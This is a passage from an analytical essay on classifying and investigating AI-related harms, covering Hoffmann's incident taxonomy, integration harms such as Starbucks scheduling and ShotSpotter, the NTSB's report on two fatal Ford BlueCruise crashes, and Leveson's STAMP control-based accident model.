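| Attacks on AI systems | An attacker changes how a system behaves | Prompts that get a chatbot past its safeguards | Usually, because a safeguard gives way |
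| AI failures | A system makes errors, malfunctions, gets worse or produces biased output | The Arkansas home-care algorithm | No, if the errors were within an accepted rate |
| Failures of human oversight | People and a system fail as a team | Drivers who stop watching the road while a car steers itself | Often a person does, but not always |
| Integration harm | A working system has harmful side effects in its setting | Starbucks' scheduling software | No |

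The last column applies the definition of malfunction used here and is not part of Hoffmann's scheme. She classifies the first three mechanisms as intentional and the other three as unintentional.

AI failures were by far the most common mechanism in the random sample, occurring in 89 of the 200 incidents (44.5%). Another 48 incidents (24%) could have been either harm by design or misuse. An incident can have several mechanisms, so the shares do not add up to 100%. Hoffmann also writes that most incidents were unintentional. If "most" means more than 100 of the 200, at least 12 involved an oversight failure or integration harm but no AI failure.

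But Hoffmann's definition of AI failure is so broad that the 89 is not a count of malfunctions. The definition would cover all 20,000 errors that the imaginary benefits agency had accepted in advance, and also the healthcare model, whose output was biased.

Some failures of human oversight also involve no malfunction. NarxCare gives American doctors and pharmacists a score for each patient's risk of misusing opioids. Its maker says that the score should inform decisions and not replace them. But many states require prescribers to consult the tool, and in some the police can see the data without a warrant. Doctors who fear for their licences therefore defer to the score, and patients in severe pain have had trouble getting their medication. The harm comes from the combination of software that produces scores, doctors who consult them as the law requires, and police who use the access that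 the law gives them.

Harm without malfunction is therefore spread across Hoffmann's scheme, and counting only integration harms would underestimate it. Strictly speaking, it also includes harm from a fraudster's voice-cloning program that works perfectly. This is one reason for a database to record intent as well, since a remedy for fraud will not help with a badly chosen target in a hospital.

### Integration harm in coffee shops and a police force

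Hoffmann uses the term integration harm only when a system works as intended and nobody means it to be harmful, attacks it or misuses it. The harm is a side effect of deploying the system in its particular setting. Amazon's search engine, for example, is supposed to show shoppers popular and relevant products. Auditors found that for common searches about vaccines, it ranked products with misinformation above products that debunked it, and that shoppers who interacted with products with misinformation then saw more of them.

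Starbucks used scheduling software that predicted how busy each shop would be and allocated shifts to match. Staff schedules kept changing, often at short notice, and weekly hours varied widely. The software prioritized saving money and did not account for workers' need for predictable hours and pay.

Better software would not have solved this, as an invented example shows. Suppose a shop has ten baristas who earn $10 an hour, and it needs 320 hours of work one week and 240 the next. A manager with a rough idea of demand might give everyone 28 hours in both weeks. A program with a perfect forecast gives them 32 hours and then 24, so each barista's pay falls from $320 to $240, a drop of 25%. The shop never pays for an idle hour, but the staff's income follows demand more closely as the forecast becomes more accurate.

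In Chicago, the harm fell on people who may never have known the system existed. The city's police introduced ShotSpotter, which uses microphones to detect gunfire, in 2016. A 2024 evaluation by Michael Topper and Toshio Ferrazares, which Hoffmann cites, found that over the next six years the system led to about 70 dispatches a day, twice as many as before. It also found that officers were slower to set off for 911 calls, reached the scene later and were less likely to make an arrest.

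A perfect detector could have had the same effect. If each of the 70 dispatches kept one patrol car busy for half an hour, they would use up 35 car-hours a day, whether or not anyone had fired a gun. Unless the city added cars, those hours would be unavailable for other police work. False alarms would make this worse, because the police would gain nothing from the time spent, and an analyst might then reasonably record an AI failure as well. Hoffmann's point does not depend on how many of the alerts were false.

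Hoffmann acknowledges that the boundaries of this category are uncertain. Intent is a matter of degree, and much harm comes from companies that were negligent or recklessly ignored foreseeable risks. Separating integration harm from harm by design requires knowing what people inside the company had considered, which is rarely public. She therefore assumes that harm was unintended unless there is evidence otherwise. For example, she thinks it unlikely that Starbucks meant to cause hardship. That seems fair, but a company that kept such software after hearing its workers' complaints would be harder to classify.

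This assumption tends to make integration harm look more common than it is. Press coverage probably has the opposite effect. The AI Incident Database depends on journalists, who prefer striking events such as deepfakes to less dramatic harms such as unstable work schedules, and Hoffmann suspects that integration harm gets less attention than the misuse of generative AI. Some harms, such as the effect of AI companions on people's relationships, seldom appear as separate incidents. Nobody knows how far these errors cancel out, so even an exact count of integration harms in the database would be a poor guide to how often they happen.

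### What larger studies have counted

Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2025) looked at a narrower set of systems in *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI*. They collected 499 incidents involving AI that produces text, images, audio or video from the AI Incident Database and AIAAIC, a similar public repository. They left out the OECD's monitor because software curates it and its definition of an incident is broader. Two of the researchers practised on a random tenth of the incidents, coded the rest independently, and discussed every disagreement until they agreed.

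The researchers began with the list of engineering failures in *The Fallacy of AI Functionality*, but it did not cover enough of what they found, so they added categories for problems in how people used the AI. Their final classification has 14 failure modes in four groups and 41 kinds of harm in 12 groups. Most of the incidents arose from how people used the systems, with malicious use prominent among them, and most harmed people other than the user.

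This supports the case for recording harm whatever its cause, because a database of broken AI models would have missed many of these incidents. But two of the study's coding rules affect its results. The researchers looked for the technical or user issue that contributed "most proximally" to the harm. In a fraud with a cloned voice, that rule points to the fraudster rather than to a developer who released the tool without checks, although coders could record more than one failure mode. The researchers also assumed the worst when reports were unclear. For example, when a chatbot persuaded someone to have their dog put down, they coded the incident as if the decision had been wrong.

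Li and colleagues' finding need not conflict with Hoffmann's, although AI failures were the largest group in her sample. Hoffmann sampled AI of every kind, including risk scores and driver assistance, which are much less useful to a malicious user than a general-purpose image or voice generator. The mix of incidents is also changing. The MIT AI Risk Repository reports that the share of incidents that people caused intentionally rose every year from 2021 to 2025, and that systems for generating video, voices or images now account for about half of all reported incidents.

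*When AI Fails, What Works?* (Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues, 2026) draws on far more material. The researchers combined 9,705 news articles from the OECD's monitor, the AI Incident Database and AIAAIC, and used a language model to extract what people had done in response to each incident. The model found such actions in 6,893 articles, or 71%. An article about disturbing videos on YouTube Kids, for instance, mentioned that YouTube had removed more than 50 channels and restricted some videos by age.

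The researchers started from an existing MIT taxonomy of ways to reduce AI risk, which had four categories: governance and oversight, technical and security controls, operational processes, and transparency and accountability. They added four more: corrective and restrictive actions, legal and regulatory enforcement, financial and market controls, and avoidance and denial. The eight categories contain 32 labels, nine of them new. The model assigned labels 23,994 times, about 3.5 per article, and 9,629 of those assignments (40%) used a new label. The paper's headline figure, a 67% expansion, is the ratio of those 9,629 assignments to the 14,365 that fitted the old taxonomy.

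These are shares of responses, not of causes. Popchanovska and colleagues conclude that AI failures rarely come from isolated technical defects. That may be true, but their labels cannot establish it, since a company may withdraw a chatbot because it malfunctioned or because it worked and people hated the result. The study also counts articles rather than incidents, so an incident that many outlets covered can count many times. It does show that researchers can learn something useful from incidents without knowing the cause. The category for avoidance and denial is especially relevant because it lets a database record that a company rejected responsibility without accepting that the company was right.

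All of these studies share the problem that news coverage and harm can change independently. According to Booth (2026) in TIME, reports of AI incidents rose by 50% a year from 2022 to 2024, and by October 2025 the year's total had passed that of 2024. Some of that growth must reflect wider use of AI, but some may reflect greater interest among editors. The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* sorts coverage into 14 themes and finds that some are growing as a share of coverage, some are shrinking, and others come and go.

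### A precedent in car safety

Car engineers already have a separate category for hazards that involve no fault. The international standard ISO 26262 covers hazards caused by malfunctions in a vehicle's electrical or electronic systems. ISO 21448, a 2022 standard on the "safety of the intended functionality," covers hazards that remain when everything works as designed but the design is not good enough for the situation.

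ISO 21448 calls such a shortcoming a functional insufficiency. The specification may be incomplete, as when nobody considered a certain kind of junction, or the technology may not perform well enough, as when a camera can't pick out a pale object against a bright sky. The insufficiency does no harm until the car meets a triggering condition, which is a set of circumstances that exposes it. The standard also covers misuse that the maker could reasonably foresee.

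The Williston crash happened before the standard existed, but it fits this scheme well. The Tesla's emergency braking was not designed for a lorry crossing the road ahead, which was an insufficiency. The lorry's turn was the triggering condition, and the driver's inattention was foreseeable misuse. An engineer could agree with NHTSA that the car had performed as designed and still classify the problem under the standard.

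The category also comes with a procedure for engineers. They classify driving situations as known or unknown, and as hazardous or harmless. They then redesign the car or restrict its use to deal with the known hazards, and test it widely to discover the unknown ones. Integration harm has no such procedure. The standard is also easier to apply than a label for AI in general, because its users are engineers who have access to the design and agree that a crash is a bad outcome. A company that buys scheduling software may not accept that unpredictable hours are a hazard.

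### Whether the label explains enough

Critics can fairly object that "integration harm" names the setting of a harm but not its mechanism, even though Hoffmann lists it as a mechanism. The Starbucks and Chicago cases share the label but need different remedies. Starbucks could have told its software to keep each worker's hours steady. In Chicago, the same number of officers had to answer both the alerts and the 911 calls, so the city needed more officers or a rule about which alerts could wait. Someone who knew only the label could not choose between these remedies, and might stop looking for the mechanism because "unsuitable setting" sounds like an explanation.

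The label helps a little in choosing a response. Hoffmann says security practices may reduce misuse and attacks but do nothing about integration harm. To address integration harm, she recommends assessing a system's likely effects before deployment and consulting the people it will affect. Starbucks' baristas, for example, could probably have predicted the problems with their hours.

The better reply is that a count of harms can show where to look for a mechanism before anyone knows what it is. ETS, a testing company, used voice recognition to catch people who had sent someone else to take their English test for a UK visa. Over three years the software flagged 97% of the recordings as suspicious. Two staff members had to agree before ETS invalidated a result, yet ETS invalidated more than half of the flagged tests, and the British government cancelled visas based on these decisions. A reviewer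 who listened to one recording at a time might have noticed nothing odd, but the total should have alarmed anyone who saw it, even someone who didn't know how the software worked.

But that total was informative only because ETS knew how many recordings it had checked. Incident databases seldom have the equivalent figure. Twenty reports about scheduling software would suggest a serious problem if fifty shops used it and a much smaller one if fifty thousand did, and journalists rarely find out how many shops use it.

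## The view that each serious accident needs a full investigation: the NTSB

Finding out how a system caused harm requires inspecting the machine, reading its logs and questioning the people who built and used it. People who want investigators to do this after every serious AI accident usually take the NTSB as their model.

This approach is attractive because investigators do not have to decide in advance whether anything broke. They start from the event and can attribute it to a worn part, a poor design, a missing rule, an inattentive driver, or several of these together. The NTSB's report on two fatal crashes involving BlueCruise, Ford's hands-free driving system, is a good test of the approach because investigators found no mechanical defect in either Ford that predated the crash.

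### How an investigation works

Congress requires the NTSB to investigate every civil aviation accident in the United States and significant accidents in other kinds of transport, including roads. The NTSB is independent of the agencies that regulate transport and, unlike NHTSA, is not part of the Department of Transportation, so it can examine the regulator's conduct along with everyone else's. In the BlueCruise report, *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026), the NTSB found that NHTSA had missed a legal deadline for a rule on technology to stop impaired driving, and that the delay was still exposing the public to danger.

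The NTSB does not assign fault or legal liability, and federal law bars the use of its reports in lawsuits for damages. That should make people more willing to talk to investigators, although one of the two Ford drivers still declined, through his lawyer, to be interviewed.

The NTSB can investigate only a few road accidents. *Opening Remarks on the Fatal Crashes*, by its chair, Homendy, gives an estimate of 39,345 deaths on American roads in 2024. The board has been particularly interested in partial automation, such as Tesla's Autopilot, since the Williston crash of 2016, and it investigated three more such crashes from 2018 and 2019. NHTSA told it about the first BlueCruise crash, in San Antonio, but it learned of the other, in Philadelphia, when a state police officer asked one of its investigators whether the agency had any experience with the system. Chance therefore plays some part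 in which accidents the NTSB investigates, so nobody could use them as a sample to estimate how often such systems fail.

Organisations that were involved in an accident, or that have useful expertise, can join the investigation as "parties". Parties contribute staff and evidence, but the NTSB writes the analysis. Ford was a party to both BlueCruise cases, as were the police forces that responded. Ford's technicians decrypted the cars' data with tools that nobody can buy, and the NTSB acknowledged that without this help it could not even have established that BlueCruise was on.

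A company under investigation supplies much of the evidence, so the NTSB's main protection against being misled is to check what the company says against other sources. For example, a module in the San Antonio car should have stored data about what the sensors detected, but it saved nothing from the crash. Ford suggested that the car had lost electrical power. The NTSB pointed out that police video showed the car's hazard lights flashing afterwards, and it did not determine why the module had failed to save the data.

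The NTSB's investigators specialize in areas including vehicle automation, human performance and crash reconstruction. Some of their work has little to do with software. In the San Antonio crash, neither the Ford driver nor a witness remembered seeing lights on the car the Ford hit. The NTSB examined the bulbs in a laboratory and found a stretched filament. Filaments stretch when a bulb is hot at impact, so at least one rear light had been on.

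The NTSB rules out factors before it discusses causes. In both cases it excluded the Ford driver's licence, the Ford's mechanical condition, the road and the weather. In San Antonio it also excluded intoxication of the Ford driver and unfamiliarity with the car. Investigators therefore have to check the familiar explanations and say which ones do not apply, which protects against a weakness of databases that infer causes from similar incidents.

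In June 2025 the NTSB published hundreds of pages of evidence from the two cases. Its four board members debated the staff's draft report at a public meeting on 31 March 2026, a little over two years after the crashes. The final report contains 20 numbered findings, the probable cause and contributing factors for each crash, and recommendations.

### Two crashes in eight days

BlueCruise combines lane-centring steering with adaptive cruise control, which holds a set speed and keeps a distance from the car ahead. Drivers may take both hands off the wheel on certain mapped highways, but they must keep watching the road. A camera on the steering column tracks where they look. Both cars were 2022 Mustang Mach-Es with the same software version, and both were in hands-free mode.

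At 9:48 p.m. on 24 February 2024, a Ford was travelling at 74.7 mph in the centre lane of Interstate 10 in San Antonio, Texas, where the limit is 70. It hit the back of a Honda CR-V that had stopped in the same lane, and the Honda's driver died. The NTSB could not establish why he had stopped, but his blood alcohol was about four times the level at which Texas presumes that a driver is drunk. Police saw no signs that the Ford's driver was intoxicated. He was following directions on the car's central screen to a charging station. He had a clear view of the Honda for about 400 metres, or 12 seconds, and a driver ahead of him had changed lanes in time to avoid it.

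At 3:16 a.m. on 3 March, the other Ford was travelling at 72.4 mph through roadworks on Interstate 95 in Philadelphia, where the limit was 45. According to the police, a Toyota Prius had broken down in the left lane and the driver of a Hyundai Elantra had stopped behind it to help. A car ahead of the Ford swerved around them and crashed further on. The Ford then hit the Elantra and drove it into the Prius. The crash killed the Prius driver, who was standing in the road, and the Elantra driver, who was getting out of his car. The NTSB estimated the 23-year-old Ford driver's blood alcohol at 0.14 to 0.19 grams per decilitre, when the legal limit was 0.08, and tests also found cannabis. Two seconds before the impact, the car's camera recorded her holding what was probably a phone at the top of the steering wheel.

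In both crashes, neither the driver nor the car braked or swerved.

### How the design choices combined

Two systems in each Ford could in principle have braked for a stopped vehicle. One was adaptive cruise control, but Ford had designed it to ignore stationary vehicles at speeds above 65 mph. At long range, sensors are more likely to mistake a sign or bridge for a stopped car, and Ford did not want its cars to brake suddenly on a highway for no reason. The owner's manual did not mention the 65 mph cut-off.

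The other system, automatic emergency braking, had no such cut-off, but it acted only when the combined camera and radar data reached the top of a confidence scale from 0 to 5. In Philadelphia, the car did not detect the Elantra until 0.4 seconds before impact, and then with a confidence of 0. Ford told investigators that it would not expect current systems of this type to react to a stationary car in such conditions. The main safety organisations' tests with a stopped car went no faster than about 50 mph at the time. The NTSB concluded that the Fords' collision-avoidance systems likely could not handle approaching a stationary vehicle at highway speed at night.

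Hands-free BlueCruise still worked at up to 80 mph. The driver, who had little to do except watch the road, was therefore the only dependable protection against hitting a stationary vehicle on a dark highway at speeds between 65 and 80 mph.

Ford relied on the camera to keep that driver attentive. If the driver looked away from the road for five continuous seconds, the car gave an alert, then stronger ones, and eventually slowed down. But looking back at the road for only 0.2 seconds normally reset the timer.

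Here is an invented case. A driver looks at a screen for 4 seconds, looks at the road for half a second, and keeps doing this for an hour. The timer never reaches 5 seconds, so the car never gives an alert. But the driver's eyes are off the road for

4 ÷ (4 + 0.5) = 89%

of the time, and at 75 mph the car covers about 134 metres during each look at the screen.

The San Antonio driver's last five seconds were similar. He looked at the screen for 1.4 seconds and the road for 0.4, the screen for 1.6 and the road for 0.4, then the screen for 1.0 and the road for 0.2. The car's software rated him as attentive throughout those five seconds. It had alerted him 29 and 8 seconds before the crash, and each alert meant that he had looked away for at least five seconds. The NTSB calculated that he had looked away for 14 to 20 of the last 30 seconds.

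Other designs add up short glances away from the road. Euro NCAP, a European programme that rates cars for safety, gives its top ratings only to cars that warn drivers who have looked away for a total of 10 seconds out of 30. Under its rules, the count resets only when the driver looks at the road for two seconds. The San Antonio driver would have exceeded that limit unless he looked at the road for two full seconds at some point.

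In Philadelphia, the car recorded the driver as looking at the road throughout the last five seconds before the crash, so the timer was not the problem. NTSB investigators tested the gaze detection in November 2024 with a parked Mach-E at a Ford site in Dearborn, Michigan. They adjusted the seat and steering wheel to match the image from the crash and asked a man of similar height to look at various markers and at a phone that he held above the wheel. The car nearly always recognised when he was looking just below the windscreen, but whenever he looked at the phone, it recorded him as looking at the road. The test shows that the Philadelphia driver could have been reading her phone without getting an alert, though it does not prove that she was.

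Ford also equipped the car with a system that detects speed limits and adjusts the cruise speed to them. Drivers could leave it off while using BlueCruise, or set it to allow up to 20 mph over the limit. The NTSB inferred that it was off in Philadelphia because the car was going more than 70 mph, and the system would have allowed at most 65 under the 45 mph limit. The car kept no record of the setting, so this inference depends on the camera having read the temporary 45 mph signs. If the system had instead used the car's map, which still gave the limit as 55, it could have allowed 75.

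| Design choice | San Antonio | Philadelphia |
|---|---|---|
| Cruise control ignores stationary vehicles above 65 mph | Car was above that speed | Car was above that speed |
| Emergency braking needs the highest confidence | Did not brake; detection data missing | Did not brake; confidence was 0 |
| A brief glance resets the distraction timer | Happened repeatedly in the last five seconds | No sign of it in the last five seconds |
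| Looking at a phone above the wheel counts as looking at the road | No sign of it | Probably |
| Speed-limit system is optional and allows 20 mph over | Would have allowed the car's speed | Probably off |
| Driver can switch off emergency braking | Left on | Left on |

The NTSB listed the off switch, shown in the last row, among Ford's deficiencies even though neither driver had used it. It reasoned that the switch removes a layer of protection just when drivers may be paying less attention. A thorough investigation can thus find a hazard that played no part in the accident and so would not belong in a database of incidents and their causes.

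### Whether the cars worked as designed

The NTSB wrote that the failure of the warning and braking systems to respond effectively in these crashes was "not unexpected", given how far the crashes went beyond the standard tests, but it did not go as far as saying that every system in the car had done what Ford designed it to do. It also thought it unclear whether anyone should have expected the warning and braking systems to act in time. According to the owner's manual, they could detect stationary vehicles at any speed up to the car's maximum, but might perform worse at night. A driver who had read the manual could reasonably say that the braking system fell short of that description, even though it behaved as Ford's engineers expected.

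The drivers' role is easier to classify because, as at Williston, each was supposed to watch the road and didn't. Neither crash is therefore a pure case of harm without malfunction. But the drivers' lapses do not explain why a car that could steer itself at 75 mph was so poor at detecting a stopped vehicle or a driver who wasn't looking.

### Two statements of probable cause

The NTSB states probable cause in a few formally worded sentences. In San Antonio, it determined that the probable cause was the Ford driver's failure to respond to the stationary Honda because he was distracted, probably by the navigation screen, and relied too heavily on the automation. It also found that two other factors contributed. The Ford's automation, including its emergency braking, could not detect and respond to the Honda, and the Honda was positioned in the lane as it was possibly because its driver was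 drunk.

In Philadelphia, the NTSB again found that the probable cause was the driver's failure to respond. This time it attributed that failure to alcohol, whose effects cannabis may have worsened, and to distraction, probably by a phone. It traced the distraction to her overreliance on the automation and misuse of it. The contributing factors were her speed and Ford's "inadequate integration" of its speed management system with BlueCruise, which had allowed her to drive that fast.

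Both statements put the driver first, but the rest of their content differs more than the cars' behaviour did. Neither car detected the vehicle ahead in time to respond, yet the NTSB listed this as a contributing factor only in San Antonio. The wording also differs, since "inability" describes a limit of the technology and "inadequate integration" criticises a choice that Ford made.

The difference has a reasonable explanation. The Philadelphia car was going 27 mph over the limit, and the NTSB concluded that at 45 mph its warning and braking systems would have been more likely to help. The San Antonio car was only about 5 mph over, and at 70 mph it would still have been well beyond the range of the tests. But someone filling in a database from the two statements would record a sensor limitation in one case and a design failing in the other, even though the cars were the same model. They would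 also miss the driver monitoring, which the NTSB criticised in its findings but left out of both statements.

### Does a probable cause point at the wrong thing?

A common criticism of this format is that it draws attention to whatever a person did last. The BlueCruise report contains some good evidence for this criticism. In it, the NTSB cites decades of research showing that people are bad at monitoring automation and tend to become complacent. It also notes that driver inattention or distraction, stemming from overreliance on automation, was among the probable causes in every one of its earlier investigations of partial automation. It seems odd to put the driver's mistake first in the explanation when research predicts it and different drivers keep making it.

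The order also affects what the public hears. NTSB (2026) headlined its news release "NTSB Finds Automation Overreliance Contributed to Two Fatal Ford BlueCruise Crashes". The text deals mostly with weak federal oversight and flaws in Ford's design, but many people read only headlines.

Defenders of the NTSB can reply that the lessons about the wider system are in the findings and recommendations, and in this case they are right. The NTSB made one new recommendation to the Department of Transportation, three to NHTSA and two to Ford. It did not ask drivers to behave better in any of them. Even on drunk driving, it repeated an earlier call for cars that can detect an impaired driver and prevent them from driving normally. The NTSB evidently did not think that the probable cause was the best place to intervene.

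This reply works for anyone who reads the whole report, which is more than 100 pages long, but less well for a journalist or database editor who needs a sentence or two. Canada's Transportation Safety Board avoids the problem by not naming a probable cause. It lists its findings on causes and contributing factors together, and puts hazards that did not contribute to the accident, such as Ford's off switch, under a separate heading for risks. An agency that investigated AI accidents could copy the NTSB's methods but use the Canadian format.

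### Recommendations and what became of them

NTSB recommendations are not binding. The board sends each one by letter, asks for a reply, publishes the reply and grades it as acceptable or unacceptable. In letters dated 14 April 2026, NTSB (2026) asked the Department of Transportation, NHTSA and Ford to respond within 90 days.

The NTSB urged Ford to make its driver monitoring add up short glances, distinguish looking at a phone from looking at the road, and give alerts sooner. It also wanted BlueCruise to require that emergency braking be on and to set tighter limits on speeding. Both recommendations cover only new vehicles, not cars already on the road. The NTSB asked NHTSA to require better driver monitoring in all new cars with partial automation, and made two other requests about crash data. It asked the Department of Transportation for guidelines that would, among other things, tie the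 maximum speed of such systems to what they can handle.

During the investigation, Ford told the NTSB that its software balances the risk of missing a hazard against the risk of braking unnecessarily, and that it believed its handling of false detections was consistent with the rest of the industry. NHTSA told investigators in July 2025 that it had enough expertise to develop standards for driver monitoring on its own, and it presented early research that November.

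The NTSB's recommendations have had mixed results. In 2020 it asked NHTSA and SAE International, an engineering standards body, to develop those standards together. SAE never replied, and six years later NHTSA had still not proposed any. The European Union began requiring distraction warnings in new models in 2024. In 2026, the NTSB closed three recommendations from the Williston investigation as unacceptable, almost nine years after making them.

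Some of the NTSB's other advice has fared better. Ford was not among the six carmakers that received the Williston recommendations on driver attention and unsuitable roads, because it did not yet make the kind of car they covered. But its BlueCruise system restricts hands-free driving to mapped highways and tracks the driver's gaze with a camera, and the NTSB gave Ford credit for both. This suggests that a nonbinding recommendation can describe where an industry is heading or help to push it there, though it doesn't prove that Ford was following the NTSB's advice.

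NHTSA had also acted on one of the gaps before the report came out. Under a rule it issued in May 2024, most new cars will need, by September 2029, emergency braking that avoids a stationary vehicle at speeds up to 62 mph, including at night. Between 62 and about 90 mph the brakes only have to come on, but that could still make a crash much less severe. In an example from the NTSB, a car traveling at 74 mph starts braking at the distance it would need to stop from 62 mph, and hits the stationary vehicle at about 39 mph. One study that the NTSB cites puts the risk of serious or fatal injury in a rear-end collision at about 76% at 74 mph and below 1% at 39 mph.

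Ford has continued to expand BlueCruise. Drivers have now covered a billion hands-free miles with it (Dnistran, *Ford’s BlueCruise Driving Assist System Hits 1 Billion Hands-Free Miles*). Two investigations cannot show whether those miles were safer or more dangerous than ordinary driving. By the end of 2025 Ford had reported three fatal crashes with partial automation in use, but the NTSB doubts that such reports are complete.

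In December 2026 Ford announced a second generation of the system. Levin reports in *Ford Is Coming For Tesla FSD. So Is Everyone Else* that it will handle highway interchanges and merges under the driver's supervision. That makes the advice on driver monitoring more urgent. The NTSB cites a field trial in which drivers turned to other activities considerably more often with a newer system than with an older one from the same carmaker, because the newer one could steer for longer without a break.

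## The view that accidents come from inadequate control: STAMP

A statement of probable cause reduces a long investigation to a few events and conditions that investigators choose. Leveson argues that the choice often reflects the investigator more than the accident. In *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems* (2004), she proposed a different approach, the Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes (STAMP). An investigator using STAMP asks what was supposed to keep the system within safe limits and why it didn't.

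### The trouble with chains of events

Most accident reports describe a chain of events, each leading to the next and ending in the accident. Safety engineers often picture this chain as a row of falling dominoes. They also use the Swiss cheese model, in which each safeguard is a slice with holes and an accident happens when the holes line up. In slides published by SINTEF, a Norwegian research organisation, Leveson treats all of these as the same model drawn in different ways. She accepts that it works well for simple systems and broken parts, but asks whether it gives the most useful explanation of accidents in complicated systems.

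One difficulty with tracing a chain of events is that an investigator can always go back another step, so the "root cause" is wherever the investigator decided to stop. Leveson thinks people looking for someone to blame tend to stop when they find a suitable person.

The links between events are also open to choice. In 1995 an American Airlines Boeing 757 crashed near Cali, Colombia. The pilots had asked to approach by way of a radio beacon called Rozo, and one of them typed "R" into the flight management computer. The approach chart used R for Rozo, but in the computer R stood for a different beacon, near Bogotá, and the aircraft turned towards the mountains. Nobody disputes these events. Leveson lists seven explanations of how they were connected:

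- The pilot did not check what the change would do to the flight path.
- The captain entered the beacon without the usual check by the other pilot.
- The chart and the computer used different identifiers.
- The computer gave no warning that the first beacon on its list was not the nearest.
- The airline had not trained its pilots to expect duplicate identifiers.
- The supplier of the charts and navigation data had not told airlines about the differences.
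- No international standard covered such databases.

Each of these is enough to explain the sequence, and each suggests a different repair.

Explaining an accident as a chain of events also puts too much weight on the last event before it. The gas leak at Bhopal, India, in 1984 began after a maintenance worker washed a pipe without first inserting a safety disk. By then the plant's managers had cut staff, put off maintenance and turned off the refrigeration. Leveson concludes that if the disk had been in place, something else would have set off an accident. Nobody can check this, but a similar, much less harmful leak the year before makes it plausible.

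Leveson is especially wary of explanations that end with human error. People rarely follow written procedures exactly, because they have to get the work done, and when staff follow every rule as a form of protest, production can break down. Investigators can nearly always find someone who broke a rule before an accident, so she is not surprised that they blame operators for 70–80% of accidents. This complicates sorting incidents by whether a component malfunctioned, because a worker who departs from the written procedure formally counts as having malfunctioned, even if everyone in the plant does the same thing every day and the managers know it.

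### Safety as a matter of control

Leveson calls safety an emergent property, meaning that it comes from the way the parts interact and cannot be found in any one of them. An engineer can test a valve's reliability on a bench, but whether the valve is safe depends on what it is connected to. Making a part more reliable can even increase the danger. In *Engineering a Safer World*, Leveson gives the example of a pressure tank that is made stronger. It bursts less often, but it bursts at a higher pressure and does more damage.

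STAMP starts from constraints, which are limits on how a system may pursue its goals. A chemical plant's goal is to make chemicals, and one constraint is that it must not poison the neighbours. In STAMP, accidents happen when the system does not enforce its safety constraints. This can result from a broken part, a missing requirement, a bad interaction between working parts, or a manager's decision to save money. STAMP therefore treats harm without malfunction like any other accident.

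Constraints can conflict, and somebody then has to decide between them. For example, the doors of an automated train must stay shut unless the train has stopped at a platform, but they must open anywhere in an emergency.

A controller, which can be a person, a computer program or an organisation, enforces constraints on a process. It sends commands to the process and receives feedback on what it is doing. It also needs a representation of the process, which Leveson calls a process model. A thermostat's process model may contain only the current temperature and the target, while an air traffic controller's covers dozens of aircraft and where they are going.

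Many accidents happen because the process model is wrong. Leveson mentions accidents, including Three Mile Island, in which operators commanded a valve to move and an indicator showed that it had. The indicator was wired to show only that power had reached the valve, and the valve had not moved. The principal at Kenwood High School also had an outdated picture of the danger, because feedback that the gun alert had been canceled never arrived.

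Software that only gives advice is also part of the control loop. Leveson argues that it can be critical to safety, because the advice shapes a person's decision and a mistake in it can lead to an accident. She rejects the argument, which companies sometimes make, that such software can't be critical to safety because a person makes the final decision.

Control loops form a hierarchy. An operator supervises a machine, managers supervise the operator, a regulator supervises the company, and a legislature gives the regulator its powers. A diagram of this hierarchy is called the control structure. It usually has two sides, one for the people who develop the system and one for those who run it, because an operating company depends on the developer's assumptions about how people will use the product. At every level the analyst looks for the same problems: a missing constraint, a constraint that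 wasn't passed down properly, a constraint that the people below aren't enforcing, and feedback that comes too late. A standard can take years to change, and the technology it covers may change in the meantime.

### The reactor that did what it was told

Leveson's clearest example is an accident at a chemical reactor in England, which she takes from the chemical engineer Trevor Kletz. A computer controlled the flow of catalyst into the reactor to drive the reaction and the flow of cooling water to a condenser to carry away the heat. The programmers were told that if any fault occurred in the plant, the computer should leave every control as it was and sound an alarm.

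The computer received a signal that a gearbox was low on oil. It sounded the alarm and left the controls as they were. But catalyst had just gone into the reactor, and the computer had only begun to increase the cooling water, so the flow stayed low. The reactor overheated, a relief valve opened, and the contents escaped into the air. The software had met its requirements, and no other component had failed.

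At the top of the control structure for this accident were the people who decided what the computer should do if a fault occurred. They passed the instruction to the programmers, who built it into the software. The computer sent commands to the catalyst valve and the water valve, and sensors around the plant sent signals back. The alarm was a message to the people running the plant.

The analyst next asks how each command could be unsafe. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) lists the four possibilities the method covers. The examples here apply them to the reactor.

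| How a control action can be unsafe | Example in the reactor |
|---|---|
| It is not given | The computer never increases the water after adding catalyst |
| It is given when it causes a hazard | The computer adds catalyst while the condenser is out of service |
| It comes at the wrong time or in the wrong order | The computer adds catalyst before enough water is flowing |
| It stops too soon or lasts too long | The computer stops increasing the water before the flow is high enough |

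The last row describes the accident, since the computer began to increase the water and stopped too soon. An analyst could reasonably choose the third row instead, because the catalyst went in before the cooling was adequate. The choice matters little here because the four kinds are prompts to help people find dangers, though this overlap means they would make poor labels for counting accidents.

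The unsafe control action leads straight back to the instruction. Leaving everything alone is sensible if the plant is in a state where it can safely stay, which is true most of the time. It was not true in the short period between adding the catalyst and reaching full cooling. Some invented numbers show how easily people could miss this. If a batch takes eight hours and the cooling takes ten minutes to build up, then the share of alarms that would arrive in the dangerous period is about

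10 ÷ 480 = 2%.

The instruction would do no harm in the other 98%. The software would pass every test of whether the computer froze its controls after an alarm.

Leveson says the missing constraint was that water must be flowing into the condenser whenever catalyst starts to flow into the reactor. For the programmers, this means the software must always open the water valve before the catalyst valve. Her wording is a little too weak, because some water was already flowing when the alarm sounded. The rule needs either to require enough water or to let the computer keep increasing the flow after an alarm. Her version is still a much better guide to a repair than "software failure", a phrase she considers useless and misleading on an engineer's diagram.

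### Using the model before and after an accident

STAMP is a theory of why accidents happen, and STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis) is a method for applying it before one occurs. Leveson and John Thomas explain the method for working engineers in the *STPA Handbook* (2018). A team agrees on the losses to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them, draws the control structure, identifies unsafe control actions, and then works out how each could occur. The analysis can begin before there is a detailed design, when changes are still cheap.

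CAST (Causal Analysis based on System Theory) is a method for analyzing an accident after it happens. It has five steps, according to Ecosyste.ms' *Causal Analysis based on System Theory (CAST)*, a summary of Leveson's handbook on the method. *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (2026) shows what the steps produce by describing parts of Leveson's own analysis of a 2014 explosion at Shell's chemical plant in Moerdijk, the Netherlands.

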